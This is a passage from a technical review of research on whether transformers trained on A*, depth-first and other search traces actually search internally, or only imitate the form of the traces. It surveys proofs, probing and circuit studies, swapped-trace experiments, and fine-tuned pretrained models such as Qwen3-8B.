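For the maze models, the first check would be whether a program can fill the gaps in a trace without searching, as with shortened traces. If it can, the model is still searching in the text. Editing a trace, as described for the swapped-trace models, would show whether the plan still depends on it. If an edit changes the model's plan before GRPO but the same edit doesn't afterwards, the model stopped relying on its trace during training.

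Valmeekam and colleagues could also reward a correct plan only when its trace is valid. If accuracy rose as much as it did without this condition, the model would have improved by running A* more reliably. If it rose much less, that would suggest that the original gain depended on departing from A*.

### Depth-first search from reward alone

All these models began by imitating a search. But *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple transformer can learn depth-first search with no examples to imitate.

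The task is to find a goal hidden at one of the endpoints, or leaves, of a tree. Each point above the leaves has $k$ branches. At each step, the transformer receives only its current position and whether that position is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal. It also has access to all its earlier observations and moves. It can go down any branch or back up. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An illegal move, such as taking the same branch from the same point twice, ends the attempt.

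The network has two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier information. One looks up the branches already tried at the current point and lowers their scores. The other looks at the type of place. It raises the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at a branching point. Numbers chosen to fit the construction in the paper show how the two produce a search when $k = 3$:

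| Situation | Untried branch | Tried branch | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New branching point | +2 | – | −6 |
| Two branches tried | +2 | −28 | −6 |
| All three tried | – | −18 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | −2 | – | +6 |

The network almost always makes the move with the highest score and picks at random between ties. It therefore goes down an untried branch if there is one, and goes back up only from a wrong leaf or after trying every branch. This is depth-first search in random order. The network leaves an exhausted branching point because the penalties on the tried branches outweigh the penalty on going up, not because of any single rule.

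Yang and colleagues prove that training reaches this solution in two stages. On trees one level deep, the network learns to return from wrong leaves and to avoid repeating a branch. It still fails on deeper trees, with a success rate that shrinks roughly as $1/k^{l-1}$ for a tree of depth $l$, because it has never had to go up from an exhausted branching point. Training on trees two levels deep strengthens the penalty on tried branches until the network learns to go up from these points. The network then succeeds with high probability on trees of any depth up to a limit $L$ fixed in advance.

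The proof needs strong assumptions. Most attention weights are fixed at zero, the symbols for different places don't overlap, and every branch is equally likely to lead to the goal. In the second stage, only the weights that penalise tried branches continue to train. The bound on training time also grows as $k^L$, so success on deeper trees requires much longer training even though the training trees stay shallow.

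The rules of the task also leave the network little to discover. If it leaves a branch unfinished and goes back up, it can never return, because taking that branch again would end the attempt. Breadth-first search is therefore impossible, and depth-first search is the only way to be sure of finding the goal. The network can choose only the order in which it explores the branches. The result shows that reward can lead a transformer to a correct search algorithm, but doesn't show whether reward can lead it to the best algorithm when several would work.

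Unlike in the maze experiments, the network here can't write an illegal step and still get the reward, so its record of moves can't differ from the search it carries out. The environment also keeps track of the current position, which a trace-trained model has to do for itself.

In simulations with three branches per point, Yang and colleagues trained the network for 1,000 steps on one-level trees and 49,600 on two-level trees, then tested it on trees up to four levels deep. The results broadly matched the theory. In a second simulation, some branches were more likely than others to lead to the goal, and later rewards were worth less than earlier ones. The network learned to try the likelier branches first, which it could only have learned from the rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that this order gives the shortest searches on average and that their network can represent it. Their evidence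 that training finds this order when some branches are likelier than others comes only from the simulation.

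## What does the network compute while it writes a trace?

Most tokens in an A* trace are easy to predict. Once a model has written the first coordinate after `close`, the second coordinate and the two costs usually repeat an earlier `create` line. The hard tokens are the one or two that determine which cell to close. Before writing them, the network has to recover the frontier from the text so far and find the lowest $f$ in it. The frontier never holds more than two cells in the 3×3 maze from earlier, but it can hold dozens in a 30×30 maze, and their `create` lines may be a thousand tokens apart.

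The `create` lines require a different kind of lookup, because the network has to check the neighbours of the cell it last closed against the walls and the earlier lines. Theorists have worked out the minimum number of layers such steps require, but much less is known about how trained networks perform them.

### A search step in three layers

In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that three transformer layers are enough for a simple search they call greedy leaf sampling, which always follows the best value seen so far. In their task, the model does not see the search tree in advance. At each step it names a state to visit, and the environment returns the state's children and a value between 0 and 1, which is a noisy estimate of the reward below that state. The model then chooses its next state from the frontier. Under greedy leaf sampling, it picks a child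 of the state with the highest value.

The proof gives explicit weights for a trace that has a `?` before each state the model selects and a `#` before each list of children:

1. In the first layer, each state compares the number of `?` and `#` marks before it. A state that the model selected has one more `?` than `#` before it, while a state in a list of children has equal numbers.
2. In the second layer, each listed child copies the nearest value before it, which belongs to its parent. Selected states get a score of −1 instead.
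3. In the third layer, the last `?` in the trace collects the scores of all the states, and the network outputs the state with the highest total.

Suppose the root R has value 0.3 and children A and B. The model has visited A, which has value 0.6 and children C and D.

| State | Score as a listed child | Score as a selected state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | −1 | −1 |
| A | 0.3 | −1 | −0.7 |
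| B | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| D | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

The network picks C or D at random. (It actually averages the scores, but this gives the same order.) It never lists the frontier. It doesn't pick visited states because the −1 outweighs the score they had as children.

The same idea could probably handle the choice of cell in a `close` line, although Kim and colleagues did not build an A* network. A `create` line would count in favour of a cell and a `close` line against it, with a low $f$ replacing a high value. The network might need an extra layer to combine the tokens of each line, but even the smallest Searchformer model has six decoder layers, so depth is unlikely to be the limit.

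Other policies need more layers. A path-based policy starts from the root at every step and walks down the tree until it reaches an unvisited state, choosing a branch at each level. UCT, the best known of these policies, favours branches that have led to high values or that it has seldom tried, so the network needs running totals of visits and values for every state. Kim and colleagues' construction for path-based policies has twelve layers. The first few add up these statistics, the next few link each state to its parent and children, the tenth scores the branches, and the last two handle the start and end of the walk. Here the model writes down the whole walk, so it chooses only one branch at a time.

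Both constructions idealise the transformer. Each attention head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, there is no layer normalisation, and the part of each layer that processes tokens individually can compute any function. The network also needs a separate coordinate for every state that could appear during the search. For a budget of $T$ steps and at most $B$ children per state, the three-layer network has a width of $10 + TB$, or 110 for 50 steps in a binary tree and 4,010 for 1,000 steps with up to four children per state.

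The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist. Training adjusts random initial weights to predict tokens, and it may produce weights that compute something else but predict the training traces almost as well.

### Depth-first search, built and learned

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that training on traces can find the right weights for depth-first search. The prompt lists the one-way connections in a graph, and the trace lists the nodes in the order the search visits them. The paper first shows that two layers are enough. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the end of a connection also records where the connection starts, and each node in the trace also records the node before it.

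The second layer has two attention heads that vote on the next move. The forward head adds points to every child of the current node and subtracts the same number from every node already in the trace. The backtracking head gives fewer points to the node from which the search first arrived. Suppose the search reached node 5 from node 1, has visited its child 2 and returned, and has not yet visited its other child, 7. If a forward vote is worth 2 points and a backtracking vote 1, the scores are:

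| Node | Forward head | Backtracking head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (visited child) | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 7 (unvisited child) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 (parent) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model moves to 7. After it returns from there, 7 scores zero as well and the parent wins. (Negative totals count as zero, so the forward head can't cancel the vote for the parent.)

A single layer can do this only if it is far larger. Ma and Sojoudi measure size as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. For $N$ nodes with many connections, the size of one layer must grow at least as fast as $N^2$, while two layers need only about $N \log N$. Without the first layer, no token records a complete connection, so the last position would have to collect the whole list and pair up the ends itself.

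Ma and Sojoudi then worked out mathematically the exact path that gradient descent takes when it trains the second layer's attention weights on a small set of traces. The traces all come from one graph, with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. One node in this graph has several dead-end children, which the search visits in turn. They prove that the trained network's error goes to zero on every graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops.

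This seems to conflict with the maze results, where training on half a million loop-free Wilson mazes did not prepare a model for mazes with loops. The reason is probably that the two algorithms use their record of visited states differently. Depth-first search keeps coming back to a branching point and has to check which branches it has tried, even if the graph has no loops. A* never returns to a cell like this, so on loop-free mazes a model can do without most of the check. The proof also makes the network's task much easier by fixing the first layer in advance, along with the parts of the second layer that determine what each head adds or subtracts. Training only has to set where the heads attend.

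In an experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs. The last positions it got right were those where the current node also connects back to its parent. In these positions, both heads add to the parent's score, so the parent competes with the unvisited children.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for learning from reward. Neither proof covers A*, which has to compare costs across the whole frontier, whereas depth-first search uses only the current node's children and parent.

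Extra layers can also let a model look ahead before it writes a move. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, a network with $k \geq 3$ layers moves straight to a child if the goal lies within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps of the current node along that branch. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight. A network like this would write shorter traces than ordinary depth-first search because it does part of the search internally.

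### Equal scores, different choices

Kim and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate their search policies. The models had eight layers and a width of 512. Each learned from traces of one policy, taken from a set of 20,000 traces on 200 problems, 30% of which they held back for validation. The main task was to find the best of eight goals in a binary tree of depth 6 within 50 steps, and the second was to navigate 4×4 mazes. On ten new problems of each kind, with 100 runs per problem, the models found the best goal about as often and as quickly as the policies they had learned from.

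These models had an easier task than the networks in the proofs, because at every step the text listed the complete frontier and the model only had to output the number of one entry. The experiment therefore tests whether a transformer can learn to choose from a frontier, but not whether it can recover one from a long trace.

Two searchers can also get the same score while making different choices. To compare the choices directly, Kim and colleagues gave each model the original policy's trace up to some step and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next state. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

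$$D_{KL} = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the policy's probability of choosing state $x$ and $q(x)$ is the model's. It is zero if the two always agree and rises when the model gives little probability to states the policy often picks.

For example, suppose the frontier consists of one state just below the root and eight deeper states on the other branch. A policy that chooses uniformly from the frontier picks each state with probability 1/9. A policy that walks down from the root, choosing a random branch at each level, reaches the shallow state half the time. If the eight deep states share the other half equally, a model that should have learned the second policy but follows the first has a divergence of about 0.46. Its score might not suffer on trees where good goals are equally likely to be anywhere, but it would on trees with goals near the root.

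The divergence was low for models trained on leaf-based policies, which choose directly from the frontier, and much higher for models trained on path-based policies. So the models trained on path-based policies matched their teachers' scores without fully copying the teachers' choices.

Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the training traces don't include the walk down the tree, so the model has to do the whole walk internally before it outputs a state. This seems convincing, since their own construction needs twelve layers even when it writes the walk out, and the trained models had eight. (There may be a shallower construction that nobody has found.)

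The second reason is that path-based policies involve randomness, and the order in which they visit some states makes little difference to the result. This explains why the scores did not fall much, but not why the probabilities differ, because next-token training penalises every departure from the policy's probabilities, even those that don't affect the result. Randomness alone can't explain the difference either, because uniform leaf sampling is the most random policy and its copy was among the closest.

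This comparison comes close to the per-step test that the maze experiments lack. It also avoids the problem with Gandhi and colleagues' overlap scores, which fall even when two searches differ only in length.

Kim and colleagues tested the models outside their training range, with more than 50 steps, fewer than eight goals, mazes with fewer walls, and trees deeper than six levels. Even with the frontier written out at every step, performance held up only near the training conditions and declined further away. Deeper trees were the hardest change. Kim and colleagues suspect the cause is the models' short context and limited size.

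### Records scattered through the text

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the layout of the trace strongly affected what a transformer could learn. On the simplest task, visiting every node of a tree, models learned breadth-first order reliably but failed at depth-first order. A depth-first search has to confirm that it has visited all of a node's children before it leaves the node, and those visits are scattered throughout the trace.

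Phua and colleagues measured this with trees in which a single root has $k$ children. If the network retrieves each visit correctly with probability $r$, it gets all of them right with probability

$$r^k$$

and the measured accuracy followed this curve closely, except at 128 children. With $r = 0.99$, accuracy would be 96% for four children but only 53% for 64. When they changed the trace so that each step lists the children already visited, the models learned depth-first search as easily as breadth-first search.

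An A* trace scatters its records in the same way, so larger frontiers should lead to more errors. One of the most common errors in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models is closing a cell that is not in the frontier, which is what a failed retrieval would look like. The result also helps explain why Kim and colleagues' models copied leaf-based policies so well, since their traces listed the frontier at every step. The two-layer network for depth-first search avoids the problem because its heads add up votes exactly, whereas standard attention takes a weighted average, in which any one record counts for less as the text grows.

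Phua and colleagues found a second problem, which remained even when every step fully described the current state. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on traces from programs that solve logic puzzles and colour graphs. A separate program worked out the consequences of each decision, and the transformer had to choose the next move, or backtrack if a contradiction had appeared. The right decision depends only on the current state, but the models sometimes decided differently when they reached the same state by different routes. They had learned to use features of the search history that correlated with the right decision in training.

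The remedy was to stop each step from attending to earlier ones. The model could then see only the problem and the current state, so its decisions no longer depended on how it had reached that state. This would not work on Searchformer's traces as they stand, because an A* trace describes the current state only through its history.

### Circuits in models that never saw a trace

Researchers have worked out in some detail how two small transformers find paths, but neither learned from search traces. Both had to find the next step of a path internally, as a solution-only model does.

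In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the model reads a list of one-way connections between nodes, a start node and a goal node, and outputs the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It has six layers, each with a single attention head. The researchers changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They used the results to reconstruct the sequence of operations behind each answer.

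Researchers found that the network uses a method called *path merging*. At each node's position in the input, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from that node. If the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The network does this for all nodes at the same time, and the distance covered can double with every layer. This is much closer to breadth-first search from every node at once than to A*, because the network follows all branches in parallel without backtracking.

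Path merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers and none of an untrained network's. However, the trained models did not always merge the largest sets available. A model trained on problems with a lookahead of up to 12 (roughly, the number of steps it must search to rule out the wrong branches) needs only four doublings and has six layers, so it could solve its training problems without merging efficiently. This inefficiency also explains how it failed on harder problems. Its accuracy was 99% at a lookahead of 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and to about 50% from 17 on.

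The method also became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero, and making the networks bigger did not help. The researchers then trained models on the steps of two kinds of written-out search. In the first, the model predicted the next node in a depth-first trace. In the second, it alternated between choosing a visited node that still had unvisited children and naming one of those children, much as A* alternates between `close` and `create` lines. Three or four layers were enough, but both tasks became harder to learn on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

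Searchformer handles far more states than these graphs contain. This may be partly because a maze cell's neighbours follow from its coordinates, while in a random graph the model has to look up every connection. The researchers did not apply their circuit analysis to the models trained on written-out search, so nobody knows whether those models also use path merging.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer model that finds the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. They trained it on 150,000 trees, each with its correct path, and it solved 99.7% of new ones. They found that the model works backwards from that leaf. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. Each of the other five layers then looks up the parent of the node reached so far, so the model can climb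 five levels before it outputs a step.

They checked this by causal scrubbing, which replaces an attention head's output with its output on a different tree. If a head writes down the node a certain number of levels above the goal, swapping in its output from another tree with the same node in that place should change nothing. With these swaps, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

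For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins the pieces at the end. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions, predictions on short paths hardly changed, but those on long paths got much worse. In hard cases, the network falls back on favouring children that have children of their own, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end.

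Climbing a tree from the goal requires no search because each node has only one parent, so the model avoids the branching that makes the forward direction difficult. It would need even fewer layers if it could write down the climb. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a single-layer construction that writes one step at a time and reads it back.

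The swapped-trace models, which solve mazes while writing traces for other mazes, could be using the tokens of the irrelevant trace as spare positions, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model uses commas. If so, the activations at those tokens should contain pieces of the real route before the model starts writing its plan.

### Probes of search-trained models

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the network may not be using it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

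There seems to be no published study of whether a model trained on A* traces represents the frontier, the closed set or the costs. The closest is *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), which probes a model trained on traces from a Sudoku solver. The solver applies two rules of deduction, then guesses a digit and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the model filled in 97.5% of new grids correctly, and probes could read structured information about the puzzle from its activations. But the main probes use activations at the position just after the clues, before the model has placed a digit, so they show how it represents the puzzle at the start and give little evidence about how it tracks guesses during the search.

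In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model during a search. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on Countdown with rewards for correct answers, without showing it any search traces. It learned to list attempts in sequence and mark each with either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. A probe could predict which mark was coming with an accuracy above 90% in most layers. By adding the probe's direction to the activations, the researchers could make the model mark a wrong answer as a success or a right one as a failure.

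They also found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attend to the target number in the prompt when the model reaches a correct answer. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising a solution. Switching off other small groups of heads had the same effect, so those three are not the whole mechanism. Similar components existed in the model before the reward training, which suggests that the training made use of them rather than creating them.

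| Study | What the model learned from | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | The next node on a path | Path merging |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Complete paths | Backward chaining from the goal |
| Lee and colleagues | Rewards for correct Countdown answers | A check against the target |
| *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* | Sudoku solver traces | A representation of the puzzle |

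Checking whether a number equals the target is the simplest part of a Countdown search. Probing for the heuristic, which Gandhi and colleagues left out of their traces, would reveal more. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* argues that a model has to internalise such unwritten parts to predict the search accurately. If so, a probe should recover a Stream of Search model's estimate of how far the remaining numbers are from the target, and changing that estimate inside the model should change which state it explores next.

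For A*, the best place to probe is the word `close`, just before the model outputs a cell. The whole text always determines the frontier, but a probe at this position can read only the information the network has gathered there. The probe could be trained to predict which cells are on the frontier and the cost of each. As with the per-step test, the most useful cases are those where A* jumps back to an old cell. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much they can predict when the network hasn't learned to track the frontier.

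A researcher could next change the activations by running the model on two traces that differ only in the cost of one frontier cell, then copying the activations that encode this cost from one run to the other. If the model follows A*, raising the cost of the best cell should make it close the second-best cell instead. If it has learned a better heuristic, its choice should depend less on the printed costs than on some other quantity in the activations, perhaps a more accurate distance to the goal. A model that had learned only what traces look like might represent the last few cells it wrote but not the whole frontier.

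A probe at the end of the prompt could also test whether the model has found the route before it writes any of the trace. Even if it has, it might still rely on the trace when it writes the plan. Erasing the route information and checking whether the plan changes would show whether the model uses it. Lehnert and colleagues have released their code, and these experiments would not need much computing power because their smallest maze model has only 15 million parameters.

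## Do the findings hold for pretrained language models?

Unlike a transformer trained from scratch on mazes, a pretrained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and code, which probably includes many descriptions of A*. Pretrained models are closer to the systems people use, but their results are harder to interpret because search traces make up only a tiny part of their training data.

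### The maze experiment with Qwen3-8B

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their swapped-trace experiment on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies on solutions alone, correct traces and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. For the fine-tuning they used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The traces were in English, with one sentence for each cell that A* adds to the frontier or closes. The sentences followed a fixed format, so a program could still check them.

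| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The large benefit of swapped traces disappeared with Qwen3-8B. For the small models trained from scratch, swapped traces had raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83%. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all of these mazes after training on solutions alone, which left little room for improvement. It had plenty of room to improve on depth-first mazes, but swapped traces did not help there either. This adds to the evidence that the small solution-only model was a weak baseline, although Qwen3-8B, besides being pretrained, is about twenty times larger and was given the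 mazes in a different notation.

Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on depth-first mazes, which have the longest corridors. Puduppully and colleagues found a similar pattern in school arithmetic, where relevant traces mattered most on problems with many steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that their findings can generalise to pretrained models, and point out that fine-tuning on incorrect traces brings large gains over the base model. That comparison is misleading, because the base model had no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on solutions alone brought larger gains on four of the five kinds of maze. The finding that a transformer can solve these mazes without a relevant trace does hold for pretrained models.

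The model trained on correct traces also copied A* better than any of the group's small models did. Every trace it wrote for a Wilson maze passed the validator.

Mazes with loops remained difficult. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the fine-tuned model produced both a valid trace and a correct plan 18% of the time, and only about a third of its correct plans followed a valid trace. This is better than the small Wilson-trained models did, and pretraining may have taught it to check for repeated cells, which Wilson mazes never require. But many of these mazes may have been easy, since the base model solved 14.5% of them without fine-tuning. The Searchformer-style generator rejects trivial problems, and the fine-tuned model produced both a valid trace and a correct plan on only about 0.4% of its mazes. Like the small models, it seems to have learned a version of A* that works mainly in corridors.

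The sample trace in the paper is puzzling because it begins by closing the goal and ends at the start, and its cells don't match the start and goal in the accompanying prompt. This may just be a mistake, but if the real training traces also ran backwards, the model would have to solve the maze internally to compute the length of the path before writing its first line.

### Wrong traces in question answering

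In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer questions about short passages. Each training trace first names the type of question and then quotes the relevant fact.

In one example, the passage lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question asks where else he worked during his time at Haigazian University. A correct trace quotes the line about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. The incorrect traces give a wrong type and a wrong fact but keep the correct answer. After training on incorrect traces, the Llama model quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college and then correctly answered with the museum, which it can't have taken from the fact it quoted.

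Bhambri and colleagues report that incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. The 28% figure is hard to interpret. If it is a share of all test problems, it is low partly because the models often failed to write a correct trace. A trace can also be partly wrong and still contain the answer. In the museum example, the Qwen model trained on correct traces gave the wrong question type but quoted the right fact.

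Unlike swapped traces, these incorrect traces quote the passage in the problem and never use the right fact. A model has to identify that fact to avoid it reliably. The traces also contain no alternatives or backtracking, so the study tests whether intermediate text has to be correct, not whether a model searches in it.

In the same study, fine-tuning larger models on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the best accuracy, but participants rated those traces the least interpretable of the four kinds compared.

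### Fine-tuning a model to search for papers

Kim and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to imitate search policies, also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a more realistic task. The model starts from one academic paper and has to reach another by moving between papers that share an author. At each step, it scores the path so far from 0 to 1 and chooses the next paper. In some runs, an ordinary program chose the next paper instead, using the UCT policy with the model's scores. The table shows how often each version reached the target.

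| | The model chooses the next paper | UCT chooses the next paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.262 | 0.286 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.548 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on search trajectories unlocks the model's search abilities. However, fine-tuning helped just as much when UCT made the choices and the model could contribute only scores. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better heuristic, meaning better estimates of which papers are close to the target, rather than from a better search procedure.

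The test was also small. The scores and their standard errors are consistent with a set of 42 problems, which would mean the model went from 11 successes to 21 and UCT added two more. The training data mixed UCT searches with trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model from Google. There are no separate results for the two sources, so we can't tell how much the model learned from UCT and how much from Gemini.

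Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B searched poorly even on the kind of artificial tree the small transformers had searched, which requires no knowledge of the world. It found the best goal about as often as a program that picked states from the frontier at random, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell short of the best search algorithms. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models. The task also scattered the frontier across up to 50 conversation turns, a layout that Phua and colleagues found difficult for small transformers too.

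### Backtracking examples before reinforcement learning

Reward can strengthen a search strategy only if the model already uses it occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains why reinforcement learning helps some language models more than others. They rewarded two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for correct answers on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failed attempts more often than Llama did.

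The researchers then *primed* the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of examples before reinforcement learning. Each set contained 1,000 Countdown solutions written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some sets showed only backtracking, while others combined it with checking results, setting subgoals or working backwards from the target.

| Priming examples for Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
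|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All four behaviours | Similar to Qwen |
| All four behaviours, but every final answer wrong | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of matching length | 30–35% |

The success of the wrong answers resembles the swapped-trace result, but the two experiments removed different things. A failed Countdown attempt ends in the wrong answer, but it still uses the numbers in the problem, compares results with the right target and drops branches that miss it. The placeholder tokens did not help, and they are a closer match to swapped traces because neither has any connection to the problem.

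But placeholders also contain no attempts that reinforcement learning could improve. A better comparison would pair each Countdown problem with Claude's attempts at a different problem. If training on these mismatched pairs worked as well as training on the original examples, the model would need to learn only what backtracking looks like. If it failed, the attempts would have to be about the problem they are paired with.

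Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to count the behaviours, but these counts cannot show that the steps were valid or that a model used them to find its answer. The priming experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the behaviours while keeping the later training the same. The wording also did not reliably show whether a model was checking its attempts. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and just listed attempts until one worked. It must still have recognised the target, perhaps with attention heads like those that Lee and colleagues found in another Countdown model.

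In a further experiment, they traced the difference between the two models to pretraining. They had a language model rewrite mathematical texts from the web as questions with worked answers, in one version with many instances of the four behaviours and in another with few. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the first version, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, while the second version brought limited gains. A modest difference in pretraining text can therefore determine whether a model later learns to search.

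### What pretraining makes impossible to control

Outside researchers don't know what text most pretrained models were trained on. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems during pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format. Its 1.3% score before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because a model that can solve mazes still fails if it writes its answer in the wrong format. Fine-tuning on increasing numbers of mazes would help test this. If a few hundred examples were enough, the model probably had the skill already.

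Prior knowledge also makes it harder to tell whether a model learned A* from its traces. The prompt in the Qwen3-8B experiment names A*, so the model could draw on explanations and code from pretraining as well as the traces. Researchers could instead train it on an invented algorithm with an unusual rule for choosing the next cell. Knowledge of A* would then help much less, and a model that followed the new rule on unfamiliar mazes would almost certainly have learned it from the traces.

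Newer work keeps the traces checkable but has the same difficulty with prior knowledge. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* translates A* searches for logical proofs into English. Each entry gives a new proof step, the rule that produced it and the earlier steps it depends on. Unlike Searchformer's traces, these record what A* adds to the frontier but not what it removes. A program can check that each step follows logically, but it has to infer the expansion order from the references to earlier steps.

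*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) fine-tunes a model, ChainSearch, on Countdown traces from a modified A*. The traces contain the word BACK whenever the search leaves an unproductive branch. The paper explicitly does not assume that the trained model runs A* internally or stores alternative states. This caution is justified because a model could learn when BACK usually appears without tracking the frontier.

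### Game trees from a model with known pretraining

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by doing the pretraining themselves. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained entirely on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. The transformer has the design of a language model but was not trained on ordinary language.

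Given a position, the model lists legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. For chess, it learned these estimates from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish gives its evaluation $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a percentage:

$$W = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}} - 1\right)$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a winning chance of about 59%. Even without search, the model plays chess at an estimated Elo rating of 2923, roughly the level of a top grandmaster.

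Schultz and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to write out a minimax search, which judges each move by the opponent's best reply. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the model's immediate estimate for move $a$ in position $s$, and let $s'$ be the position after that move. A search $d$ moves deeper gives

$$Q_d(s,a) = 1 - \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s', a')$$

For example, a move might seem to give a 60% chance of winning until the search finds a reply that gives the opponent a 70% chance. The move's value then falls to 30%.

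The prompt specifies how deep to search and how many moves to consider in each position. In a single response, the model writes each new position, evaluates the replies, passes the values back up the tree and chooses a move. The researchers call this "internal search" because no outside program controls it, although the model writes the search out as text. In one chess position, the model first preferred a move to d6. After looking one move further along its three best options, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

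Playing strength rose with the size of the search, up to four moves per position and two levels of depth. This adds only 4 + 16 = 20 positions to the current one. The paper plots these ratings without listing them, but it gives figures for searches that an ordinary program controls, with the model supplying the positions and values. The model's rating within the group of tested players rose by 68 points with 100 simulated lines of play and by 340 with 2,000. These gains correspond to expected scores of about 60% and 88% against the version without search.

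The ratings for the written-out search measure how well the model reaches a winning position, not how well it finishes the game, because the researchers stopped these games once either side was 12 pawns ahead. The formula converts that lead to a winning chance of about 99%. The search examples did not teach the quickest wins, so the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

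Schultz and colleagues checked 5,980 written searches and found that 99.6% had the requested shape. A correctly shaped tree can still contain wrong values or end in a move that doesn't follow from them. A program could test this by applying the minimax formula to the values at the ends of the branches and comparing the result with the model's choice. In a swapped-trace control, the model would choose a move after writing a search tree for a different position. If it played just as well, the improvement would not depend on the search in the text.

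## What do these models teach about detecting learned search?

When a language model writes out a search, it may have used that search to find its answer, or it may have found the answer some other way. With most models, nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what they learned. Trace-trained models make better test cases because researchers know which algorithm produced the training data. They can apply a proposed sign of search to a maze or Countdown model and check the result against that algorithm.

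The check is only partial, because the algorithm determines what the next line should be but not how the network produces it. Two kinds of network allow a firmer check of tests for learned search. A model trained on swapped traces writes a search through some other maze, so crediting that text with finding the path is a false positive. Kim and colleagues worked out weights with which a transformer carries out a search exactly, so a test that detects no search in a network with those weights is wrong.

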